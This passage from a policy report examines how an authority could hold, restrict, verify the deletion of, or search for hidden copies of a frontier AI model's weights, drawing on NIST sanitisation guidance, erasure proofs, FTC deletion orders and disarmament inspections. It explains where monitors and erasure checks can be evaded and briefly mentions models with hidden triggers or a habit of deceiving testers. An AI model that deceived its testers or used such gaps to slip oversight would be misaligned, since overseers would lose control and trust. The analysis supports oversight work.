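In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues also ban interactive coding in the part of the network that holds the weights, so engineers must test and sign all code before it runs there. Large transfers between sites must go on encrypted drives, which they concede might make training across several sites infeasible. An exempted run would therefore probably need to stay in one building.

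Even then, a chip has to decrypt the weights before it can calculate with them, and they stay readable in its memory for the whole run. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) discusses two possible ways around this. Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on encrypted data, and secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate together without revealing their shares. Martic and colleagues judged in 2018 that both were too slow for training large networks.

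The practical alternative is a chip that isolates its memory from the rest of the machine. Thiergart and colleagues find that current products fall short. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, memory isolation depends on a secure area in the server's main processor, and manufacturers don't claim to protect against physical attacks. A developer owns the building and employs the engineers, so it has ample opportunity to carry out such an attack. Inspectors would therefore have to watch the machines as well as the checkpoints.

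Deployment during the exemption weakens the arrangement further, because every server that handles customer requests also needs unencrypted weights in memory. An exemption could delay deployment until the authority has approved the finished model, or allow it only on machines that the custodians supervise. It would also have to deal with developers who train a model hoping that the custodians will one day release it.

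## Deleting the weights

After deletion, a developer that wants the model back has to train it again rather than hope that custodians will one day release it. If every copy is deleted, there is nothing left to guard. Destroying a copy that inspectors have in front of them is fairly routine, but copies missing from the inventory are a separate and harder problem.

### Destroying a known copy

Ordinary deletion often removes only a file's entry in the drive's index and leaves the data in place. Sanitisation makes the data unrecoverable for a given level of effort. The standard American reference is *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The current edition, Revision 2 (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), replaced the 2014 edition in September 2025. It refers readers to other standards for the details of most techniques but still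 includes guidance on cryptographic erasure. The July 2025 public draft classifies sanitisation methods by how hard the data would be to recover.

| Method | What the operator does | What it protects against | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Overwrites every location that ordinary write commands can reach | Simple recovery through the drive's normal connection | The drive is damaged or has areas those commands can't reach |
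| Purge | Uses the drive's built-in erase commands or, on older magnetic drives, a strong magnetic field | Recovery in an advanced laboratory | The command doesn't work as the maker claims, or the field is too weak |
| Cryptographic erasure (a type of purge) | Destroys every copy of the encryption key | Anyone who can't break the encryption | A key survives, or someone stored the data unencrypted |
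| Destroy | Melts, burns or disintegrates the drive | Recovery in an advanced laboratory | Readable pieces remain |

Overwriting works poorly on flash drives because they spread data around to limit wear and have spare space that the user can't address. Chandramouli and Hibbard give the example of a drive with 1,024 GB of physical storage, only 900 GB of which the user can reach. The other 124 GB may still hold old data after a complete overwrite. Repeating the overwrite doesn't solve this. Some older procedures called for as many as 39 passes, but Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against these procedures in their draft because the extra passes add very little protection.

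Built-in erase commands can reach the spare areas, but the inspectors then have to trust the manufacturer. Magnetic fields don't reliably erase flash memory, and some newer magnetic drives resist the machines that wiped older ones.

Physical destruction can fail too. Bending a drive or shooting a hole through it may leave parts that a laboratory can read. Because storage has become so dense, the draft recommends shredding and pulverising only for the least sensitive data. For a model that proved dangerous, the remaining options are melting, burning or disintegrating the drives.

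Weights are harder to erase from shared storage, because the erase commands usually work on a whole drive, which may also hold the developer's other projects. The developer could delete just the weight files with ordinary commands, but these can miss fragments the drive has moved away from faulty areas. It could instead copy the other projects elsewhere and then erase the whole drive, but inspectors would have to check that no weights were copied too. A cloud company's customer can't reach the physical drives, so cryptographic erasure may be the only practical method.

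### Destroying the key

Cryptographic erasure takes a fraction of a second, however large the file is, and it works on encrypted backups that nobody has located. If the weights are in custody, the custodians can erase them by destroying their shares of the key. When any *t* of *n* shares can open the file, destroying *n* − *t* + 1 of them is enough, which means three shares under a three-of-five rule. Destroying all five is safer, because a holder may have kept a copy of a share.

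Destroying the encryption key does not delete the weights if anyone ever stored them unencrypted on a drive that has not since been sanitised. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against relying on this method even when it is only unknown whether that happened. A developer that started encrypting only after the freeze order would have left readable checkpoints on shared storage and on the local drives of its training machines, and destroying the key would not affect them. A custody arrangement can require encryption from the first checkpoint, which also makes later deletion much easier.

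Keys can also survive in backups, with an escrow agent, or on the drive itself, where encryption software often keeps them. Some drives encrypt the data key with a second key and destroy only the second one, so an older copy of the data key, locked with an earlier password, might still work. In the draft's sample manufacturer's statement, a drive that finds a defect where a key is stored tries to rewrite that location, then reports success if everything else went well. Inspectors would want the drive to report the defect as well.

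Destroying the key leaves the encrypted file intact, so anyone with a copy could recover the weights if they later broke the encryption. If the model would still be dangerous in thirty years, the authority should have the encrypted copies destroyed as well.

### Proofs of secure erasure

A developer that controls a machine could make it falsely report that the weights were erased. A proof of secure erasure is designed for this situation. The verifier fills the machine's whole memory with random data, then checks that the data is there. Random data can't be compressed, so the memory has no room left for the weights.

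*Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) counts erasure as successful if, at some moment, the device holds the same data as the verifier and that data is as large as the device's writable memory. In the simplest test, the verifier sends random data and asks for it back. Perito and Tsudik published the first protocol of this kind in 2010. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025), by Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, explains that the device in the 2010 protocol instead returns a short code, which it computes from all the data using the last bits to arrive as the key. The device can't compute the code early, so it has to hold all the data until the end.

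Sending the data takes most of the time. Scher and colleagues use 25 gigabits per second as the cut-off for treating separate machines as one cluster. At that speed, filling the 1,280 GB of memory in sixteen H100s takes 1,280 × 8 ÷ 25 ≈ 410 seconds, or about 7 minutes. Filling a 10 PB storage system over a link of 100 gigabits per second would take 800,000 seconds, or about 9 days. Ten such links in parallel would cut this to under a day.

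The verifier can also check random blocks instead of all the memory. If the developer has hidden data in a fraction *f* of the memory, *r* checks will all miss it with a probability of about (1 − *f*)^*r*. A trillion-weight model compressed to 500 GB would take up 39 percent of the sixteen chips' memory, and ten checks would miss it less than 1 percent of the time. The same compressed model would take up only 0.005 percent of a 10 PB system, and the verifier would need about 92,000 checks for a 99 percent chance of catching it.

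In some later protocols, the verifier sends only a short seed, from which the device computes the filler itself. Gil-Pons and colleagues report that an early version became very slow as memory grew, while a faster successor could prove the erasure of only one thirty-second of the memory. On the sixteen chips, that would prove the erasure of 40 GB and leave room for two compressed copies of the model.

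A device can pass the check and still keep the weights if another machine stores the random data and answers for it. Until 2019, every software-based protocol assumed that the device was cut off from outside help, for example by a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) replaces this assumption with a time limit. The verifier asks many quick questions, and a distant helper's answers arrive too late. The paper proves three such protocols secure against a helper with a slow enough connection, except for a small share of the memory. In a data centre the helper could be in the next rack, so inspectors should still unplug the network cables.

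These protocols were designed for small devices. Gil-Pons and colleagues tested seven of them on three microcontrollers with between 138 and 440 kilobytes of memory. Some protocols took several seconds even with so little memory. *Memory Wipes*, by samdorey, describes a more relevant test, in which the engineering company Amodo Design used the approach of Bursuc and colleagues on Nvidia H200 chips.

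The device has to answer each question within a millisecond. In that time its processor can compute about 40,900 hashes, but rebuilding a missing value takes at least 65,536, so a correct answer means the value was in storage. The first design would have needed 61 hours to fill 130 gigabytes of memory, because the device computed more than 2,000 values for each one it kept. Dividing the memory into smaller parts made this much faster. Scaling up the results suggests that filling the memory of one server tray with Nvidia's newer GB200 chips would take about 43 minutes.

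That estimate leaves out the disks. A one-terabyte drive took an hour and 35 minutes to fill because its write speed dropped far below the advertised figure. A tray with 15 TB could take more than 24 hours, although writing to several drives at once might be faster. Memory and disks also have to be full at the same time, or the developer could move the weights from one to the other during the test. Network switches have memory too, and samdorey leaves open how to wipe it.

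A successful test shows that a device with a given amount of memory was full of random data at one moment. The result depends on an accurate figure for the memory size. A developer able to rewrite a flash drive's internal software might hide data in the spare area, and the spare areas of five drives like the one in NIST's example could hold the compressed model. The test also can't detect copies on other machines or anything the developer loads onto this one the next day. Bursuc and colleagues distinguish their protocols from tools meant to prevent laboratory recovery.

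The test can't confirm that a key is gone either. The wiping software and drivers need some memory, which samdorey hopes to keep below one gigabyte per system. That is far too little to hold a large model, but it could easily hold a 32-byte key. Proofs of secure erasure are therefore most useful for expensive AI chips that the developer will keep for other work. Melting the drives that held the weights is simpler than proving they were erased.

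### A witnessed deletion and its certificate

An authority could adapt its rule for deleting weights from the rule for destroying chips in Article V of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. Under that rule, a broken or surplus chip counts as working until the Technical Body has arranged certification of its destruction. Destroying a chip requires oversight and an approved method, and a certificate goes to the Technical Body. Selling or reusing the parts requires express permission.

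The equivalent for weights would be to assume that every copy on the inventory still exists until inspectors certify its deletion. A drive the developer reports as lost or broken would stay on the inventory. The ban on unsupervised destruction also matters, because a developer that deletes copies on its own could destroy evidence of a breach or claim to have deleted a copy it has moved.

A witnessed deletion could go as follows:

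1. The authority confirms in writing that nobody needs the files as evidence and that any appeal is over.
2. The developer stops automatic backups and copying between sites, so that no new copies appear during the work.
3. Inspectors compare each file's hash with the inventory. Without this step, the developer could hand over a drive of random numbers.
4. The developer's staff destroy the keys, then purge or destroy each drive with an approved method while inspectors watch.
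5. Inspectors look for error messages and try to read a random sample of locations on any drive that survives.
6. Those who did the work and those who watched it sign a certificate for each device.

Chandramouli and Hibbard consider the sampling in step 5 unnecessary unless an organisation requires it. Their guideline is for owners who want their data gone, but a developer under a deletion order may want to keep the weights.

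A deletion certificate for model weights needs to identify the file, the encryption keys and any exceptions, as well as the device, the method and the people involved.

| Entry | What it should record |
|---|---|
| File | Hash, size, format and inventory number |
| Device | Maker, model, serial number and type of storage |
| Method | Technique, and the tool and its version |
| Checks | Errors, failed drives and the results of sampling |
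| Keys | Where each copy of the key was, and how its holder destroyed it |
| Exceptions | Any copy that somebody may keep, with the reason and the end date |
| People | Names, positions, signatures, date and place |

Cloud companies, outside evaluators and business partners should complete certificates for their own copies, and so should the Technical Body if it requested checkpoints during the run. Even a full set of certificates may not prove that every copy was deleted. Chandramouli and Hibbard point out that, for ordinary data, if an organisation has lost track of its drives, its records show that particular drives were sanitised but not that all of them were.

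### Orders to delete models

Regulators have already ordered companies to delete AI models, mainly because the companies built them with personal data they had no right to use. Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement. The best-known orders come from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law.

In 2019 the FTC ordered the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to delete data it had obtained deceptively from Facebook users. The order also covered any algorithms or equations derived even partly from that data. The company, which did not contest the case, had already gone bankrupt, so little of it was left to carry out the order or show compliance.

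The 2021 order against Everalbum was more specific. The company ran a photo storage app called Ever and had used customers' photos to develop face recognition. It had 90 days to delete any models or algorithms developed even partly with biometric information from the app's users. It then had to confirm the deletion in a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The successor company, Paravision, reported its own deletion, and the order did not require an outside witness.

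In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo settled a case about a weight-loss app that had collected children's data without proper parental consent. They paid $1.5 million and agreed to destroy the models and algorithms built with that data.

The FTC's 2023 order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid also covered material held by third parties. Rite Aid had used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and its system often flagged innocent customers. The order gave the company 45 days to delete the photos and videos, along with any models derived from them. It also gave the company 60 days to identify the third parties, other than government bodies, that had received such material, tell them to delete it, and ask for written confirmation. An exemption authority could impose the same duty, but it would be relying on the third parties' word that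 they had deleted the material.

Sworn statements make lying risky, which may be enough to deter a company with little reason to keep the model. The orders do not give the models' sizes, but a typical face recognition network has tens of millions of weights that take up a few hundred megabytes. The trillion-weight model in the earlier examples is several thousand times larger. A company can replace a small model fairly cheaply by training another on lawful data. A developer that has spent months and a large budget training a frontier model, and can't lawfully repeat the run, has much more to gain from keeping a copy.

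South Korea's data protection authority issued a similar order in January 2025. It found that the payment company Kakao Pay had sent the data of about 40 million users to Alipay without valid consent. Alipay had used the data to build a model that scored how likely customers were to have enough money for their purchases. The authority fined Kakao Pay and ordered Alipay to destroy the scoring model. The order shows that a regulator can tell a foreign company to destroy a model even if the company received the data from someone else.

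In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators, accepted that a regulator could order the erasure of unlawfully processed training data or, depending on the circumstances, of the model itself. Any such measure must be proportionate, which is easier to determine if the exemption states the consequence of revocation beforehand.

Copyright cases depend partly on whether the weights contain copies of protected works. In November 2025, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics and that this counted as reproduction. The same month, the High Court in London held that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion were not an infringing copy, because they did not store the pictures used in training. Both were first-instance rulings, which appeal courts can overturn. In the United States, Anthropic agreed in 2025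 to pay authors $1.5 billion and destroy its pirated book files, but the settlement did not require it to destroy any model.

All of these cases concerned the training data or how a company used its system. A revoked exemption may instead concern the model's abilities, a problem that retraining on lawful data would not fix. The orders are therefore good evidence that authorities can require deletion, but weak evidence that they could verify it if a developer were determined to keep a frontier model.

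### Why unlearning does not replace deletion

A developer might offer to remove only the dangerous part of a model. Machine unlearning is meant to remove a particular skill, or the influence of particular training data, while preserving the rest of the model. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu et al., 2025) divides unlearning methods into exact and approximate.

Exact unlearning produces a model equivalent to one trained without the unwanted data, usually by retraining all or part of the model. Under a moratorium, a full retraining run might need its own exemption. Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights so that the model resembles a retrained one, which takes far less computing power but provides weaker assurance. Xue and colleagues cite work in which a model passed one test of forgetting and failed another. They warn that a provider could publish only the favourable results,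 or exploit weaknesses in the tests to keep the data's influence while appearing to remove it.

Cryptographic proofs could help an inspector confirm that a developer applied an agreed change. In *ZK-APEX*, Maheri, Cotterill and colleagues (2025) produced such a proof for an image classifier in about two hours, without revealing the weights. They also applied their unlearning method to a small language model, with 125 million parameters. They consider proofs of full retraining impractical. Their proof shows only that the developer followed the prescribed calculation, so the inspector would still have to test whether the dangerous ability was gone.

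Unlearning also creates new weights without erasing the old ones, so even if it worked perfectly, the authority would still have to delete the original model and every earlier checkpoint. If the developer lost its exemption for exceeding the computation limit, there may be no particular skill to remove, because the whole model benefited from the extra training. Unlearning could make a modified model safer to return to hospitals, but the authority would still have to choose one of the four options for the original.

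## Checking whether hidden copies remain

An authority with a signed certificate for every copy on the inventory knows what happened to those copies, but not whether the inventory listed them all. Arms inspectors use the term completeness for whether a declaration lists everything that exists. Inspectors can check a listed copy by examining the drive it's on. To check completeness, they have to rule out copies in places nobody has mentioned, and a proof of erasure covers only the device they test. A list can be incomplete by accident, as the official count of smallpox stocks was before forgotten vials turned up. The harder case is a developer or employee who hides a copy on purpose.

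### Why deletion is hard to prove

Barnett concludes that if a model could cause a catastrophe, or help to build one that could, deleting it would not solve the problem. Even if the developer had deleted every copy, other states might have no way to confirm it.

Weights are small (around 1 TB for the leading open models), training makes many copies of them, and an insider could take one before any surveillance begins. These problems also complicate the inventory and custody. Barnett rates creating such a model as almost impossible to reverse because of them and because verifiable deletion is unsolved.

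Copies in chip memory disappear when the power goes off, so the number of copies matters less than it seems. But each of them could have been used to make a lasting copy, and the point about insiders would hold even if there had been only one. The argument is strongest for rival states that expect each other to cheat, and weaker for a medical company with little reason to hide a copy.

### How much a clean search proves

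Suppose 200 copies of a model exist, and a search finds each one with a probability of 99 percent, independently of the others. The chance of finding all of them is

0.99^200 ≈ 0.13,

or 13 percent. On average, the search would miss two. To have a 95 percent chance of finding all 200, inspectors would need to find each copy with a probability of about 99.97 percent.

A developer that keeps two of 200 copies of a model's weights still has the whole model and can make the other 198 again. Destroying 99 percent would be a good result for most weapons, because a state that hides two of 200 shells keeps only 1 percent of its arsenal.

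Inspectors don't know how many copies exist, but they can estimate the chance that one remains after a search finds nothing. Suppose they think there is a 20 percent chance of a hidden copy, and their search would find an existing copy 70 percent of the time. Out of 1,000 such cases, 200 would involve a hidden copy. The search would find it in 140 of them and miss it in 60. It would find nothing in the 800 cases with no hidden copy. So 860 searches would find nothing, and a copy would remain in 60 of those cases, or about 7 percent.

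The result depends heavily on both assumptions, as the table shows. It gives the chance that a hidden copy remains after a clean search.

| Chance of a hidden copy before the search | Search finds 30% | Search finds 70% | Search finds 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 15% | 7% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 41% | 23% | 4.8% |

The starting estimate of the chance that a hidden copy exists might be 5 percent for an honest developer whose exemption expired and 50 percent for one that has already lied to inspectors. These numbers are invented, but they show why the same search can be adequate for one developer and nearly useless for another. A 7 percent chance that a copy remains may be acceptable for a model that only slightly exceeded its computation limit, but it is very high for a model that is a tool for making biological weapons.

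### Why deliberate hiding breaks the calculation

The 99 percent figure is based on the assumption that every copy is equally easy to find. That is reasonable for forgotten backups, which end up wherever the software put them, but someone hiding a copy on purpose will pick a place they think inspectors won't look.

Suppose inspectors are certain to find 199 ordinary copies but have only a 30 percent chance of finding the one copy that an employee hid. Their chance of finding all 200 is 30 percent, and improving the search for ordinary copies cannot raise it. A high success rate with ordinary copies therefore provides almost no information about whether inspectors have found the hidden copy, which matters most.

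Searching again may not help much. If a second search also has a 70 percent chance of finding a hidden copy, and fails for reasons unrelated to the first, the 7 percent chance that a copy remains falls to about 2 percent. If it would miss the same copies as the first, the figure stays at 7 percent however often inspectors repeat it. Different kinds of evidence can also fail together. An employee who made a copy without leaving a log entry probably told few colleagues, so interviews are more likely to miss the copy too.

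An authority could estimate its detection rate by having a trusted team hide dummy files the size of the model weights in the developer's systems before the search. This estimate would be better than a guess but probably too high, because the team would have had less time to prepare than a dishonest insider and would know the systems less well.

### What each kind of evidence can miss

Transfer and storage logs are the best place to begin because they cover the period before anyone suspected a breach. Inspectors can use them to ask about specific events, such as a large outgoing transfer or a drive that left the building without a record. Logs can miss a copy made before logging began or through a route they didn't cover. Administrators may also be able to alter them, so copies of the logs held outside the company are more reliable than the company's own.

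Interviews can reveal copying that the logs did not record. Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China interview researchers who have worked on restricted topics, with the researcher's home state allowed to supervise and prevent misconduct. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff in total. Far fewer people would have had access to one model's weights, so inspectors could interview each of them separately and compare their accounts. But most would know nothing about a hidden copy, and the few who did might say less with an official from their own government in the room.

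Whistleblowers can report a hidden copy without being asked about it. The draft treaty protects employees, contractors and suppliers who report violations, cancels any confidentiality agreement that would stop them, and offers them and their families asylum. Its examples of what to report include concealed chips and undeclared data centres but not concealed weights. A hidden copy might count as a falsified declaration if the exemption required the developer to declare its copies.

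The chance that a whistleblower reports a hidden copy depends on how many people know about it. If each has a 5 percent chance of coming forward, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report is 64 percent when 20 people know and 10 percent when two do. One person can hide a drive, but running the model for a serious purpose usually takes more people, so whistleblowers are more likely to reveal a copy in use than one in storage.

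Inspections let the authority check a tip. Under the draft treaty, the Executive Council can call a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice inspection of a suspected site, and the state must admit inspectors within 24 hours of the call. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave. These terms work better for chips than for files. Moving a cluster of servers in a day without anyone noticing is difficult, but someone can send 2 TB of files over a fast connection in under half an hour, and the draft doesn't mention monitoring the network. Someone could also overwrite the drive before the inspectors arrive.

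The draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, and the Council must approve each one by consensus. The United States and China, where most frontier developers are, could therefore each block inspections on their own territory.

Intelligence agencies can search without the developer's consent. Scher and colleagues think agencies could probably locate data centres with as little computing capacity as 10,000 H100 chips, partly from their buildings and power use. A drive in a cupboard shows no such signs, so an agency would have to intercept a message about it or recruit someone who knew of it. The agency might then refuse to show inspectors the evidence for fear of exposing its source.

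The remaining evidence is the model's own output. Investigators can send test questions to suspicious services and use fingerprinting to check whether the answers match the original model's. If the authority plans to delete the original, it should first record its answers to a large set of secret test questions, or investigators may have nothing to compare. They can only test a copy that somebody offers to others, not one run in private, and a distilled model may not match.

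All this evidence becomes stronger when someone uses the copy, because use involves more people, machines and outputs. While the copy sits unused on a disconnected drive, inspectors depend mostly on someone revealing that it exists.

### Watching the chips instead

If inspectors can't find a hidden copy of the weights, they can monitor the chips that could run it. Barnett proposes this as the minimum response to a dangerous model, starting with the developer's own chips. Inspectors would either look for forbidden work, such as designing biological weapons, or check that the chips run only approved models. The second check is better for detecting a hidden copy because inspectors wouldn't have to judge the purpose of each request.

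Both approaches need to cover every place where the model could run. Scher and Thiergart consider this the main difficulty, because inspectors must know about all the inference taking place. Scher and colleagues also find it much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than that nobody is misusing an existing one. They warn that checking for misuse might become impossible if models grow more capable before an agreement takes effect.

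A 1 TB model fits in the 1,280 GB of memory on 16 H100s, the largest cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored. The limit covers the AI chips' memory as well as their computing capacity. The draft forbids using unmonitored clusters for prohibited training, but has no matching rule against running a prohibited model on them.

The chips must hold software as well as the weights. If software needs 5 GB per chip, it takes up 80 GB in total and leaves 200 GB. While a model generates text, the chips also store intermediate results for every token so far. For a model with 60 layers, this might take between 0.25 and 2 megabytes per token, depending on the design. The remaining memory could hold these results for 100,000 to 800,000 tokens, enough to generate at least 50 answers of 2,000 tokens at once.

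Sixteen H100s would also run a 1 TB model fast enough for a small team with one project, though far too slowly for a public service with millions of users. Each H100 can read about 3.35 TB from its memory per second, so 16 of them could in theory read through the model about 50 times a second. Each pass adds one token to every answer in progress. If delays between the chips cut this to 20 passes a second, and the cluster worked on 40 answers at once, it would produce 800 tokens a second, or almost 70 million a day.

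Some models, such as Kimi K3 with its 1.56 TB of weights, would not fit without further compression. The Technical Body could also lower the limit, possibly to the eight H100-equivalents mentioned in the draft. Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory, which is too little for the 1 TB version but enough for a version compressed to 500 GB. Excluding that version too would require lowering the limit to six chips.

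Such a low limit would be hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. They describe even their 16-chip limit as challenging. Smuggled chips make enforcement harder because, as Barnett notes, they may not appear in any sales records.

A patient user might not need AI chips. The draft's memory limit doesn't count a server's ordinary memory, and some servers have enough to hold 1 TB of weights. A typical large server reads that memory at somewhat under 1 TB per second, so a model that uses every weight for each token would produce a token every second or two, or roughly 50,000 a day. A model that uses only some of its weights for each token would be faster.

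Monitoring large clusters still limits what a hidden copy can do, because its owner could generate about 600 times as much text with 10,000 H100s as with 16. Keeping the model off large clusters removes much of the danger if that danger comes from thousands of instances working together on AI research. But a few hours on an unmonitored cluster may be enough to produce a single set of instructions for making a pathogen.

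### South Africa and Syria

Disarmament inspectors have also had to check whether anything remained hidden, and their results have varied widely from case to case. South Africa is the most encouraging case. It built six nuclear bombs in secret, dismantled them in 1990 and 1991, and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. President F. W. de Klerk revealed the programme only in March 1993.

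Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency therefore had to check the history of a South African programme whose weapons no longer existed. They used the enrichment plant's operating records to estimate how much bomb-grade uranium it could have made, and compared this with the amount South Africa had declared. They also interviewed staff and visited sites beyond those on the original list. They found no sign that the declaration was incomplete.

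This was strong evidence but not proof. The plant's records didn't account for every kilogram, and the government had destroyed many of the weapons documents before the announcement. The conclusion was credible because the separate sources were consistent and the government wanted inspectors to believe it. The government had given up the weapons by choice and had no obvious reason to keep one.

Syria shows what can happen when the owner does have a reason to hide something. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed roughly 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), inspectors have verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities, and all the declared chemicals removed from the country in 2014 have also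 been destroyed. But the report concludes that Syria's declaration "still cannot be considered as accurate and complete".

Inspectors suspected almost from the start that Syria's declaration was incomplete. From 2014 they listed 26 gaps and inconsistencies in it, and they have resolved seven of them. Syria had amended the declaration 20 times by October 2024, according to SNHR, a Syrian human rights group. The inspectors could tell that items were missing, but they couldn't find all of them while Bashar al-Assad's government remained in power.

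After Syria's government fell in December 2024, the new authorities let inspectors in, handed over dozens of boxes of documents, and allowed interviews with former weapons experts. Syria had declared 26 sites, but the OPCW now has information about more than 100 others that may have been involved in its chemical weapons programme. By May 2026 its teams had visited more than 20 locations. Samples from decaying barrels buried at one of them contained chemical warfare agents.

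In May, inspectors also found dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, along with thousands of pages of records. Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, according to a United Nations summary. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) links the discovery to the new government's promise to help settle the outstanding issues. Rudaw reports that by September, Syria had formally declared more production facilities and storage sites, as well as a chemical used to make nerve agents.

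Destruction has also resumed. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that inspectors verified the destruction of 42 previously undeclared bombs in August. The UN's disarmament chief called this a first since 2014 (RTHK, 2026). A first chemical missile was destroyed in November, according to Shatta's *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (2026), a report for the Syrian state news agency.

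The search has been difficult even with a cooperative government. In January, inspectors visited locations near Aleppo and learned that 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from one of them. The Syrian army opened an investigation. In March, the OPCW withdrew its staff because of fighting in the region and suspended work in Syria for several weeks. Nobody can yet say how much is left, more than twelve years after Syria joined the convention.

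South Africa and Syria differed mainly in whether they wanted inspectors to learn the truth. An exemption authority can expect behavior closer to South Africa's from a developer that reported its own model as dangerous, and closer to Syria's from one that broke the terms of its exemption and obstructed inspectors. Two cases are too few to show how often either happens.

Model weights are harder to account for than either kind of weapon. In South Africa, the capacity of one plant limited how much uranium could exist, so inspectors had a total to check against. The number of copies of a file has no such limit, because making another uses almost no resources. In Syria, inspectors could take soil samples and analyse leaking barrels years later, but a copied file leaves no residue, and the drive that held it can go back into ordinary use. The barrels were also deteriorating when inspectors dug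 them up, whereas someone can keep a file intact indefinitely by moving it to a new drive every few years.

### Custody and restriction have the same gap

A hidden copy would defeat the other three options as easily as it defeats deletion. Under a deployment ban, inspectors could log every use of the known weights and still miss a hidden copy running on a server they don't know about. Limits on a research facility's computation and outputs don't apply to a copy outside the facility. Custody also fails if one unencrypted copy survives. The chance that a copy survived the search is the same whichever of the four options the authority then chooses.

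Under custody or restriction, somebody still has to look for hidden copies, and also has to guard the known ones. The difficulty of proving deletion is therefore not in itself a reason to prefer either option to deletion.

The choice between custody and deletion can still affect how likely a developer is to hide a copy, if the developer knows beforehand which to expect. A company that hopes to get its weights back from custody would risk losing them by hiding a copy. If this lowered the estimated chance of a hidden copy from 20 to 10 percent before a search, the chance after a clean search would be about 3 percent instead of 7. An authority should not count on that effect with a developer that wants to use the model in secret, since both custody and deletion would take away the use it wants.

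## Deciding whether the loss should be permanent

The main difference between deletion and the other options is that nobody can undo deletion, since a hidden copy is equally likely to survive under any option. An authority that keeps the weights today can still delete them next year. Whether it should wait depends on what the weights might be worth later and how much harm they could do in the meantime.

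### What deletion ends and what it leaves

Deleting a model's weights is permanent. Repeating the training run would not recover them, because different random starting values produce different weights. The rebuilt model would probably have similar general abilities, but it might lack the specific fault that alarmed inspectors, such as a hidden trigger or a habit of deceiving testers. Nobody could use the rebuilt model to prove what the original did, and researchers studying the fault would have lost their only example of it.

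The ability to make such a model remains in the code, the data, the settings and the engineers' memories. Other companies also learn from the run's success. Denain and Wu (2026) note in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that a company can catch up partly because it knows a result is possible and can focus its efforts accordingly.

### What rebuilding would cost

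Repeating a successful training run costs much less than working out how to do it. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only 9.6 percent went on the final training runs of released models. The share was 12.3 percent at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6 percent at its competitor MiniMax. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. The estimates cover only three companies and have wide margins of error. If similar shares apply elsewhere, a developer who spent $1 billion on computing for a project, and who keeps the training recipe, might replace the deleted weights for $100 million to $230 million.

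Smaller runs cost even less to repeat. The earlier example of 5×10^24 FLOP would occupy 1,000 H100s for 58 days, or about 1.4 million chip-hours. At $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, the range Denain and Wu use for similar chips, repeating it would cost $2 million to $4 million. The chip efficiency they assume is also lower than the draft treaty's, which would raise the cost to between $6 million and $28 million. But Epoch AI's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models* forecast in 2024 that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued.

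These costs fall as developers find better algorithms and data, because the same ability then takes less computation. Estimates of how fast they fall vary enormously:

- Barnett cites a range of 3 to 60 times a year.
- Anson Ho's best guess, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, is about 10 times a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The published estimates that Ho collected for pre-training, the main stage of training, run from 1.1 to 300.
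- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds 16 to 60 times a year for models from 2023 to 2025.
- Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools four estimates into a figure of about 2.5 times a year. It mainly reflects the cost of running a model at a given level of ability, so it is only indirect evidence about retraining.

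The table shows what some of these rates would mean if they held steady.

| Yearly fall in computation | Source of the rate | Cost of repeating a $1 billion run after two years | Time until the 5×10^24 FLOP example needs less than 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | Lowest estimate collected by Epoch AI | $830 million | 65 years |
| 3 times | Low end of Barnett's range | $110 million | 5.7 years |
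| 10 times | Best guess in Epoch AI's article | $10 million | 2.7 years |
| 60 times | High end of MIRI's range | Under $300,000 | 1.5 years |

Once a similar model can be trained with less than 10^22 FLOP, the draft treaty's approval threshold, anyone with a small cluster could rebuild it without approval, unless the authority had lowered the threshold. Deletion therefore delays the model's return, and nobody can estimate the length of the delay to within a factor of ten.

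The estimates are poor because companies rarely disclose how much computation they used, and because models soon reach the top score on each benchmark, which leaves few data points. Ho concedes that if one critic is right, the rate in one of Ho's own papers could be up to nine times too fast.

A moratorium might also slow the fall in the computation needed to reach a given capability. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 percent of its estimated efficiency gains to two changes that help more as runs get larger: the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and training data. A cap on computation would cut off further gains of this kind. Ho finds the argument suggestive but notes that the paper extrapolated from experiments of at most 10^18 FLOP to runs of 10^23. Better data may also explain much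 of the progress, and developers could keep improving their data under a cap.

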